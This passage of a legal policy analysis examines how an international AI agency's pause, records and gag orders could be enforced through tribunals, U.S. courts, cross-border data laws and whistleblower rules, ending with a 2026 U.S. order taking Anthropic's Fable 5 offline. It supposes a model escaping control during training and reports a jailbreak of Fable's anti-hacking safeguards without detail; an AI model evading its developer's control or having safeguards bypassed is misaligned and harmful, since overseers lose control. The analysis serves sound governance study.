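The tribunal would usually ask national authorities to deliver its orders and punish anyone who refused to comply, because the judges expected national penalties to work better. It could approach a person directly only if national law allowed this or the government was obstructing the tribunal. It also had to leave searches and seizures to national authorities, with some exceptions in the former Yugoslavia. An AI agency with similar powers could write to a developer to demand its logs if the government was obstructing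 the agency, but it could not send anyone to seize them.

The ICTY also limited what it could ask a state to produce. It had to identify specific documents, explain why they mattered, avoid imposing an excessive burden and give the state enough time to comply. Under the same rules, an AI agency could probably demand the logs of one named training run. The judges rejected Croatia's claim that it could withhold documents for national security reasons. Such a right would have defeated the purpose of a war crimes tribunal, since the most important evidence in its cases is often military. An AI agency could make a similar argument if governments treated every advanced model as a security secret.

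The judgment only partly helps an AI agency. It concerned individuals rather than companies, although the Special Tribunal for Lebanon later convicted a media company of contempt. The power existed to supply evidence for criminal trials, so it would support an access order better than a pause order. It also depended on a Security Council resolution, and the United States could veto a similar resolution for an AI agency.

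The International Criminal Court (ICC) can summon witnesses without a Security Council resolution, because its members gave it that power by treaty. In 2014 it was trying William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president, and the radio presenter Joshua Sang over the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. Eight witnesses were unwilling to testify, so the trial judges ordered them to appear by video link or at a place in Kenya, and asked Kenya to compel them if necessary. The appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in *The Prosecutor v. William Samoei Ruto and Joshua Arap Sang* (2014).

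Article 64(6)(b) of the court's Statute lets trial judges "require" witnesses to attend, and the appeal judges held that this word creates a legal duty for the witness. The Statute sets no penalty for staying away, but the judges considered penalties a matter for national law. They also held that Article 93(1)(b) obliges a member state to help compel testimony on its own territory. But Kenya did not have to force anyone to travel to The Hague. During the treaty negotiations, some governments had pointed out that many constitutions do not let a state send unwilling citizens abroad to testify.

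Kenya objected that its constitution and implementing law allowed it to help only witnesses who were willing to testify. The ICC did not examine this argument, because it was deciding what the treaty required of Kenya. A government can therefore have a duty to compel a witness without having the power under its own law to do so. Several of the witnesses did testify but recanted their earlier statements, and the judges ended the case in April 2016 for lack of evidence. An AI treaty with the same wording could oblige a developer's engineers to answer questions by video, but it could not ensure that their answers were helpful.

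### Why American courts would not automatically enforce the order

The United States has never joined the ICC, and American judges do not automatically enforce the decisions even of international bodies it has joined. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, and the authorities had not told him he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners in this way. The United States had to review their convictions and sentences but could choose how. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to carry out the review, but the Texas courts refused.

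The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. Nobody disputed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally. But the majority read Article 94 of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments, as only a promise of future political action. The Charter's remedy for disobedience is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Medellín's lawyers also could not name any country that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its own courts. The President could not make the judgment binding on Texas either, because only Congress can turn this kind of treaty obligation into domestic law.

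If a treaty only had governments promise to carry out the agency's pause orders, U.S. courts could not enforce those orders without legislation. Legislation might not be needed if the treaty used stronger wording, like the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea's requirement that members of the seabed authority treat the Seabed Disputes Chamber's decisions like those of their own highest courts. But when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended joining the convention in 2007, it added a condition that the Chamber's decisions would be enforceable in the United States only under implementing legislation. The full Senate never voted on the recommendation. Senators would probably want the same condition for an AI treaty.

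Congress can give international decisions domestic force, and the U.S. Supreme Court has listed examples. One statute, for instance, requires federal courts to enforce certain investment arbitration awards as though they were final state court judgments, but it covers only payments of money. The Court also noted that American judges generally do not enforce foreign injunctions, even against private parties. A pause order is in effect an injunction, so Congress would have to explicitly make it enforceable.

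Montreal Protocol decisions resemble the orders an AI agency would issue more than ICJ judgments do, because they set rules for the future. The Protocol required developed countries to stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for uses its members agreed were critical. In March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, of which up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production. They added that each government should take its existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued because it thought the EPA should have made users draw on the stocks first.

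In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that decisions by a treaty's members were not "law" that an American court could enforce. The court described the decisions as political commitments, to be enforced through negotiation. It imagined a treaty to save fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. It observed that nobody would think this agreement had changed American law.

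The judges also warned that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress might have handed its lawmaking power to an international body or allowed that body to amend a treaty without the President and the Senate. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted a week later how much this suggestion had impressed legal commentators. But the D.C. Circuit did not decide the constitutional question, because the Protocol did not provide that such decisions would bind national courts. A court would have to decide it if Congress passed a law making an AI agency's orders binding.

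Congress had already made American law follow some of the Protocol's changes automatically. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include later "adjustments" by its members, such as an earlier deadline for phasing out a chemical. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA not to go beyond the timetable in force on 21 October 1998. An AI law could likewise accept the agency's future changes to training limits, or adopt only the limits in force on a set date. The second option would be safer constitutionally, but the limits would soon be outdated as AI developers came to need less computing power.

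### Would a law making the agency's orders binding be constitutional?

If Congress passed a statute requiring American developers to obey the agency's pause orders, a developer could argue that Congress had given away the legislative power that Article I of the Constitution reserves to it. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 1928, Congress may let others fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and the Court has not struck down a federal statute for failing it since 1935. But the cases applying it mostly concerned American officials, whom Congress can question and the President can usually dismiss.

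The Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* suggests where the limit might be. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects fees from telephone companies to subsidise service in poor and rural areas, and a private corporation helps calculate how much money is needed. The Court upheld the system six to three, partly because the FCC controlled the corporation, but the US government would not control an international AI agency. Congress could reduce this problem by listing the grounds for a pause itself and leaving the agency only to find the facts.

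Congress has sometimes given legal effect to foreign rules. The Lacey Act makes it a federal crime to import wildlife taken in violation of another country's law, even a law passed after the Act itself. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the Act in a case about illegal fishing in Bahamian waters. An AI developer could reply that the Act controls what enters the United States, whereas a pause order would control what an American company does at home.

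The Appointments Clause in Article II is a separate problem, because it requires anyone who exercises significant authority under American law to be an officer appointed by the President, a court or the head of a department. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Election Commission could not bring enforcement suits, because congressional leaders had chosen most of its voting members. A council of foreign governments would be even less suitable than congressional leaders to appoint someone who can halt an American company's work.

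The government could answer that the agency's staff exercise authority under a treaty and hold no American office. It has used a similar arrangement in trade. Since 1989, panels of American and Canadian experts have been able to review American duties on Canadian goods in place of US courts, and their rulings bind the US Commerce Department. American lumber producers challenged the panels in 2005, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case the following year, after the two governments had settled their dispute. No court has decided whether the arrangement is constitutional.

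Fines would face obstacles in Article III of the U.S. Constitution, which gives judicial power to the federal courts, and in the Seventh Amendment right to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy of misleading investors in two funds, heard the case itself and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that they were entitled to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and the accusation closely resembled fraud, which juries have decided for centuries.

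*Jarkesy* would not necessarily cover an AI agency's fines. In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed officials to fine employers without a jury trial for breaking workplace safety rules, reasoning that such rules were unknown to the traditional common law. In *Jarkesy*, decided in 2024, the Court distinguished that case but did not overrule it. A limit on the size of a training run looks more like a workplace safety rule than a rule against fraud. But the Court emphasised that the type of penalty matters more than the type of claim, so a careful Congress would provide for a jury.

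A US Supreme Court decision of 4 June 2026 shows how a court could enforce the agency's order. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay a penalty of roughly $57 million over its handling of customers' location data, and the Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court did so because a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the government wins a jury trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until then, the company faces no interest or penalty for not paying. Congress could treat an AI agency's fines the same way, although a rich developer might then choose to wait years for the trial.

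The Congressional Research Service points out that courts historically granted injunctions without a jury. A federal judge could therefore order an urgent pause within days, and a jury could decide on the developer's fine much later.

### An American official could adopt the agency's decision

Most of these objections weaken if the agency's decision has no domestic force until an American official adopts it. Under this version of the indirect route, Congress could let the Secretary of Commerce order a pause, within a set deadline, after receiving the agency's decision and confirming that one of the statute's grounds applied. The Secretary is a properly appointed officer, the statute supplies the principle, and a federal judge would decide whether to enforce the order.

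Congress has provided a similar fallback for the trade panels. If a court strikes down the rule that makes their decisions binding, section 1516a(g)(7) of Title 19 of the U.S. Code lets the President accept a decision on behalf of the United States, and the Commerce Department must then follow that decision.

Drug law already works this way. Under section 811(d) of Title 21, the Attorney General must control a drug if a treaty requires it, without making the scientific findings normally required. In March 2017 a UN commission added the synthetic opioid U-47700 to a treaty's list of controlled drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which had already banned the drug temporarily, used section 811(d) to make the ban permanent in April 2018. An international vote can thus lead to criminal liability for Americans, but the permanent ban came 13 months after the vote, which is longer than many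 AI training runs take.

It is hard to decide how free the Secretary should be to refuse an order. A court might conclude that the agency was really exercising the power if the Secretary had to adopt every order. But if the Secretary could refuse for any reason, a government could protect a developer by doing nothing.

Congress could instead let the agency's order take effect after 48 hours unless the Secretary rejected it and published the reasons. *Consumers' Research* offers some support for this, since the FCC's fee takes effect if the Commission does not act on the proposed figure within 14 days. The comparison is imperfect because the FCC's own staff announce the figure. This may still be the best available compromise, because the Secretary would at least have to make a public decision to protect a developer.

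### Orders that already cross borders

Some authorities can already send binding orders to private companies in other countries. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets a judge in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over stored data for a criminal case. The provider must comply wherever it keeps the data. A Spanish judge can therefore send an order to the Dublin office of an American email company without first asking an Irish judge to issue one.

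The company normally has ten days to deliver the data, or eight hours in an emergency such as a threat to someone's life. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a request. EU countries must allow for fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If the company refuses, the authorities in the country where it has its European office enforce the order, and they can decline only on limited grounds.

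A company can object that compliance would break the law of a country outside the EU. If the authority that issued the order wants to maintain it, a court in the authority's country must review the conflict, and the company can withhold the data in the meantime. If the foreign law forbids disclosure, the court weighs factors including the interests that law protects, each country's connection to the case and the penalties the company might face abroad.

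An AI treaty could usefully copy the eight-hour deadline and the review of conflicting laws. But the Regulation is designed to obtain customers' data, such as messages and account details, rather than a company's own model weights or test records. It works because EU countries largely trust one another's judges and share a court that can settle their disagreements.

The United States has made similar arrangements with a few allies. In 2013 a New York judge issued a warrant for emails in a drug investigation, and Microsoft refused to hand them over because it stored them in Dublin. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress resolved it through the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it.

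The CLOUD Act also permits agreements that let each country's authorities send orders directly to companies in the other. One with Britain took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024. British authorities sent American companies more than 20,000 orders in the first two years, nearly all for wiretaps.

These agreements are a weaker precedent for an AI agency than they appear from the numbers. American law generally forbids providers to give the contents of messages to foreign governments, and an agreement lifts that ban. But the duty to obey a British order comes only from British law, so the CLOUD Act gives Britain no way to enforce it in an American court. British orders also may not target Americans or people in the United States, so Congress has let foreign orders reach American companies mainly when the orders concern other people.

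Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence. The article does not mention international organisations, but a Chinese developer would still be taking a legal risk if it sent its training logs to an AI agency without approval. Article 36 does let the authorities handle requests under treaties, so if China joined an AI treaty, the treaty could require approval within a fixed time.

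American courts sometimes punish companies that rely on such laws. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks. The banks had refused to give American investigators records about a company suspected of helping North Korea evade sanctions, arguing that Chinese law required the request to go through diplomatic channels. They had reason to take the fines seriously because they needed access to the dollar. An AI agency would need similar leverage over a Chinese developer. Otherwise the developer would obey the Chinese government, which could close it down.

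### The California pause order, step by step

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty, Congress has authorised the Secretary of Commerce to adopt the agency's pause orders, and the agency has evidence that the California developer's model is escaping control during training.

1. The agency decides that the evidence meets one of the treaty's grounds for a pause, and puts its reasons in writing. This fails if the treaty does not cover the behaviour or if the United States vetoes the decision.
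2. The agency sends the order to Washington. The United States now has an international obligation to stop the run, but the company can lawfully continue, just as Texas could lawfully ignore the ICJ.
3. The Secretary reviews the evidence and issues an American order. The process is most likely to fail here, because the Secretary may doubt the evidence or want to protect the company. Unless Congress had clearly provided for it, nobody could make the Secretary act by going to court.
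4. Officials deliver the order to the company. Most companies would probably obey at this point. A company that did not could ask a judge to suspend the order, arguing that the statute is unconstitutional or that the Secretary had too little evidence.
5. The Justice Department asks a federal judge in San Francisco for a temporary restraining order. If the judge grants one without hearing the company, it can last 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. To stop the run for longer, the government needs a preliminary injunction. It would normally have to show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that an injunction is fair to both sides and in the public interest. The request could fail if the agency will not reveal its test methods, or if its inspectors claim immunity and refuse to testify.
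6. The judge grants the injunction. The company must obey it even while it appeals, unless a court suspends it. The injunction also applies to a cloud provider that knows about it and helps the company continue. The company could not escape by moving the run to its own data centre abroad, because the judge has authority over the company wherever its computers are. But a foreign partner that already had a copy of the weights might be out of reach.
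7. If training continues, the judge can hold the company in contempt, fine it for each day of disobedience, and jail the managers responsible until they comply. Large fines for past disobedience may require a jury. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned $52 million in contempt fines against a miners' union because there had been none. This step also fails if nobody notices that the company has resumed training, so the government would need access to its logs or electricity readings.

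If the officials and the judge acted quickly, the run could stop within a week of the agency's decision. From the third step on, an American official or judge would make every decision. The agency could only supply evidence and, if the order isn't enforced, complain to the US government.

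## Could a developer be ordered to keep silent?

A judge who can stop the California developer's training run can sometimes also forbid the company to talk about it. The government would find the gag order harder to defend, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech far more strongly than running a data centre.

How hard it is to justify ordering a developer to keep silent depends on what the order covers. A ban on mentioning an inspection or a demand for records stops one developer from warning the others, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the agency uses its powers fairly. If the agency suppresses a dangerous technical finding until companies have fixed the flaw, their customers keep relying on models that an attacker may already know how to break. The agency or an employer might also forbid staff to tell outsiders what they have seen at work. This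 protects trade secrets, but it can also hide the problems that the agency most needs to hear about.

### Silence about a demand for records

The FBI already issues gag orders with its *national security letters*, which require phone and internet companies to hand over customer records without a judge's approval. Under section 2709(c) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the FBI can forbid a company to tell anyone about the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still tell its lawyer and the people it needs to carry out the demand. Knowingly breaking the gag in order to obstruct an investigation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

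In 2004 the FBI sent one of these letters to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. He sued as "John Doe" because the gag forbade him to identify himself. After Congress amended the law in 2006, a recipient had to sue to challenge the gag, and judges had to accept the FBI's certification unless the official had acted in bad faith.

In December 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held both rules unconstitutional. Georgetown Law's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008) notes that the court did not require the government to go to a judge over each of the tens of thousands of letters it sends each year. The court suggested that a company could object within about ten days, and the government would then have perhaps 30 days to ask a judge to uphold the gag.

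Merrill gained little from this at first. In *Doe v. Holder* (2009), a district judge kept the gag in place after reading a government filing that Merrill could not see. The FBI had dropped its demand for the records in 2006, but Merrill could not speak freely about the letter until late 2015.

Congress wrote the objection procedure into law that year. It also required the FBI to give judges specific facts and told the Attorney General to set rules for ending gags. The FBI must now reconsider each gag three years after the investigation begins and when it closes. Companies may publish the number of letters they receive in bands such as 0 to 99.

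The phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare challenged the amended law over five letters they received between 2011 and 2013. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2017 and reissued the ruling with small changes as *In re National Security Letter* (2022). The judges held that the gag restricts speech because of its content, so the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and they found that the law passed this test. EFF, the digital rights group that represented the two companies, strongly disagreed with the ruling but credits the lawsuit with pushing Congress to change the law.

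Judges still have to decide whether there is good reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. They can read classified evidence without showing it to the company, and they can make the government return regularly to justify the gag, which one judge required every three years and another every 180 days. Judges sometimes refuse to uphold a gag. The trial judge in this case lifted the gags on CREDO's two letters from 2013 because the government's certification was inadequate.

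Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agency, and the ground that disclosure might interfere with diplomatic relations would suit a treaty body well. The agency would often need a developer to stay silent for only a few weeks, while it visited other companies, which is much easier to justify than three years.

However, the law could not silence the developer completely. The Ninth Circuit upheld the FBI's gag partly because it covered only the letter and its contents, which the government had created. The court contrasted the gag with the one in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), where the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop a reporter who had testified to a grand jury from revealing what he had known before testifying. By the same reasoning, a judge could probably stop the California developer from announcing an inspection but not from publishing its own test results. Anyone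 who read those results and noticed that activity at the data centre had fallen could guess what the developer was forbidden to say.

The gag order would not bind a newspaper that learned of the inspection, either. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court overturned a $500 fine on a publisher whose paper had accurately reported a confidential inquiry into a judge. The state could not punish an outsider for publishing the truth about its proceedings, even though it could keep them secret.

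### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers give a company a *technical capability notice*, which can require it to change its services so that the authorities can access data. Under section 255, the company may not reveal the notice without a minister's permission. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice covering encrypted data worldwide. Apple withdrew its most secure cloud storage option from Britain the same month, but could not say whether a notice was the reason.

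Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office wanted the tribunal to hide even the fact that a hearing was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges called this "a truly extraordinary step" and listed the hearing publicly, though without the parties' names. In April they also refused to keep the names and the subject of the case secret. The government lost even though British judges must accept a minister's assessment of national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed.

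Apple's first case ended in October 2025, days after news that the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple sued again in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the parties may publicly confirm that Apple has received a notice, which newspapers had first reported 21 months earlier. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the government had undermined its own policy of neither confirming nor denying such notices. The judges inferred that it had authorised officials to brief the press, and it had let Apple brief members of the US administration. The notice's contents are still secret, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep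 its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*.

The gag therefore silenced Apple while officials gave newspapers their own account. It also kept information from American legislators. The judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quotes a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. If an AI agency could impose the same gag, a California developer could not warn the people who would decide whether the United States should stay in the treaty. Any gag clause should let a company speak to its own legislature, at least in a closed session.

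### Silence about a dangerous finding

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the US government to order private inventors to keep their inventions secret. If a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and issue the order. An order lasts for up to a year, but officials can keep renewing it. About 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the patent and be imprisoned for up to two years.

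In return, the inventor can claim compensation under section 183 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor can claim once the patent office confirms that it would have granted the patent without the order. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency that requested the order can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. The invention's value is hard to prove, however, because nobody has had the chance to buy it.

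A similar rule would make an AI agency hesitate to silence a developer, since some government would have to pay. But the existing Act would not cover many important findings, because it applies only to inventions in patent applications. If a developer keeps a training method as a trade secret, or publishes it without seeking a patent, the patent office has no chance to act.

Nuclear information can be secret without anyone filing an application. The Atomic Energy Act treats all information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel as *restricted data* unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person has never worked for the government.

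The government tested this rule in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. That March, Judge Robert Warren in Wisconsin temporarily forbade publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but feared that it could help a country build the bomb sooner.

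The magazine appealed. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court decided whether the ban was lawful, and Morland's article appeared in November. The ban delayed the article for about eight months but did not stop someone else from reaching the same conclusions.

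### Could a court forbid a developer to publish its weights?

Lawyers call an order that forbids speech in advance a *prior restraint*. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, because they stop people from saying things that a court might later find lawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court voted six to three against stopping newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that standard. The Ninth Circuit has since noted that the Court's short unsigned 1971 opinion did not set a test, so the exact standard remains uncertain.

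Suppose the developer wants to publish a paper describing a much cheaper way to train models. The paper is ordinary scientific speech, and the developer knew its contents before the agency became involved, so the *Butterworth* argument applies too. The government could say that the method would help reckless developers, but it would struggle to show that the harm was immediate, since someone would first have to build a dangerous model. Another laboratory might discover the method within months anyway. A court would probably refuse the ban unless the paper gave precise instructions for something catastrophic. A ban as broad as the research restrictions in the MIRI draft would be even harder to defend.

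It is harder to say whether the First Amendment protects model weights, because a file of several hundred billion numbers works more like a machine than an argument. Courts have considered similar questions about software. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year the federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

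Programmers can read source code, but nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks, so a judge might uphold a ban on publishing a particular model's weights if tests showed that the model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The government could add that the harm would be irreparable because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The developer would answer that outside scientists need published weights to study how models work, including how they fail. That is a good argument against a ban on publishing the weights of all large models, but a weaker one against a ban that covers only a model that has failed a specific safety test.

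If a law required developers to submit their papers or models for approval before publishing them, it would probably need the procedural safeguards that the Supreme Court set for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must decide or go to court within a short fixed time, a judge must rule quickly, and the government must prove its case. An agency that took six months to review each paper would be too slow to meet these requirements.

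The agency would have a stronger case for ordering silence if it discovered a flaw itself and told developers in confidence. The information would then come from the agency, like the contents of an FBI letter, and the gag could end once companies had fixed the problem. Security researchers already work this way voluntarily. Google's Project Zero team, for instance, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details.

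### The Lebanon tribunal and the press

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon is the only international court that has tried companies for revealing its secrets. The UN Security Council set it up to try those accused of killing the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in 2005. In August 2012, the television station Al Jadeed broadcast five episodes about people it presented as confidential witnesses. In January 2013, the newspaper Al-Akhbar published the names and photographs of 32 such people, according to Naharnet's *STL Fines al-Amin 20,000 Euros for Court Contempt*. The tribunal charged both companies and a senior journalist at each with contempt.

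Its judges disagreed about whether they could try a company. The contempt rule referred to a "person", and in July 2014 one judge held that this meant only human beings. A majority of an appeals panel reversed that decision in October. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2014) reports that the panel relied on the tribunal's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. A second panel then reinstated the charge against Akhbar Beirut, the newspaper's publisher. *The prosecution of corporations before a hybrid international criminal tribunal* credits these decisions with making possible the first trials of companies in international criminal law.

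The tribunal acquitted Al Jadeed in September 2015 but fined Karma Khayat, the station's deputy head of news, €10,000 for leaving the episodes online after a judge had ordered their removal. In March 2016 the appeal judges overturned her conviction and upheld the station's acquittal. CGLJ's *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Acquits Journalist, TV Station of Contempt* (2016) explains that the prosecutor had not proved that the broadcasts were objectively likely to damage public confidence in the tribunal.

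In July 2016 the tribunal convicted Akhbar Beirut and its editor, Ibrahim al-Amin, whose newspaper had also printed witnesses' home addresses. ASIL's *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Issues Contempt Judgment* (2016) gives the grounds for the conviction. The judge fined al-Amin €20,000 and the company €6,000. According to Naharnet's *STL*, al-Amin paid in August 2018, but the company still had not. The tribunal could only remind Lebanon of its duty to enforce the sentence.

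Jacobs (2014) objected on a Leiden University blog that judges who read "person" so broadly were in effect making law, and that the same word in the tribunal's Statute did not cover companies. *A missed opportunity at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon*, from the press freedom group CPJ, argues that even Khayat's acquittal was not a clear victory for the press, because the appeal judges had passed up a chance to settle an important question. Opinio Juris' *Akhbar Beirut S.A.L. guilty of contempt, STL found* (2016) points out that the judges left it unclear which country's law decides when a company is responsible for what its staff do.

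An AI treaty could avoid most of these arguments by naming companies explicitly and defining the offence. It should also require proof of real harm, such as exposing a whistleblower or leaking an unused set of test questions. But a €6,000 fine would not deter a large developer, and after *Landmark* an American court would be very unlikely to enforce such a fine against a newspaper.

### Can staff still report a danger?

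Employers can usually restrict speech more easily than governments can, because employees agree to the restrictions. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them.

Governments can also use contracts to keep people silent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his profits from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had published it without the CIA review he had agreed to. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. An AI agency could ask developers' staff to sign a similar agreement before showing them its test methods, although courts may be less willing to enforce one against people who never worked for a government.

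American law protects some employees who break promises of confidentiality, but chiefly when they talk to American officials. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A danger counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it can arise from a model evading its developer's control. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer, or to a "Federal, State, or local government official", solely to report a suspected violation of law.

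Neither list includes an international agency. An engineer in California who sent it the training logs of an escaping model could therefore be fired and lose a lawsuit, even if the treaty encouraged such reports. Congress could solve the problem by adding the agency to the 2016 Act and forbidding employers to retaliate against employees who report to it.

The EU's rules are broader. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Workers who reasonably believe their information is true can go straight to the authorities, and an employer that punishes them cannot use a confidentiality clause as a defence. If the employer dismisses them afterwards, it has to prove it had another reason. Workers can go public if nobody takes appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or immediately if the danger is imminent. But the directive does not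 override laws on classified information, so a government could remove much of this protection by classifying an agency's findings. A treaty should therefore not let a gag order block a report to the agency or a national regulator.

### The inspectors' own silence

Inspectors who see a developer's weights and training methods also have to keep quiet, but their duty mainly protects the developer, which can release them from it by agreeing to publication. A gag order on the developer protects the agency's work, and only the agency or a court can lift it. The IAEA relies only on its inspectors' duty of confidentiality and leaves plant owners free to talk about inspections.

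If an AI agency could silence both its inspectors and the developer, nobody who was present could describe an inspection that went wrong. Confidentiality has caused disputes at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) even without a gag on the inspected party. Internal documents leaked in 2019 showed that OPCW inspectors disputed the organisation's finding that chlorine had probably been used as a weapon in Douma, Syria. An inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality, and the Director-General said they were not whistleblowers. A later OPCW investigation, published in 2023, blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. The inspectors may well have been wrong about Douma, but governments argued for years over whether the OPCW had suppressed their views. An AI agency would face the same suspicion if it dismissed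 an inspector's warning about a model. An independent reviewer with access to the confidential file could help settle the matter.

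## What procedural protection would a developer be owed?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no independent reviewer to turn to, and it switched both models off for everyone. This seems to be the first time a government has forced a frontier model offline worldwide. Although the order came from a national government, it is the best evidence so far of what happens when a developer receives something like a pause order with almost no procedural protection.

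### Eighteen days without Fable

Fable and Mythos came out on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model, but that Fable was public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while only selected security partners could use Mythos. On 11 June Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards.

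Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a company source, officials called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models were still running when the written order arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

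The letter required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use the models, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees in California. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was available again the next day.

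The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites officials who called the order a last resort. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), says that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

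Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global (2026)). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from the same center later tested Fable's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A reviewer would have wanted to ask how that finding fits with the government's evaluation, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

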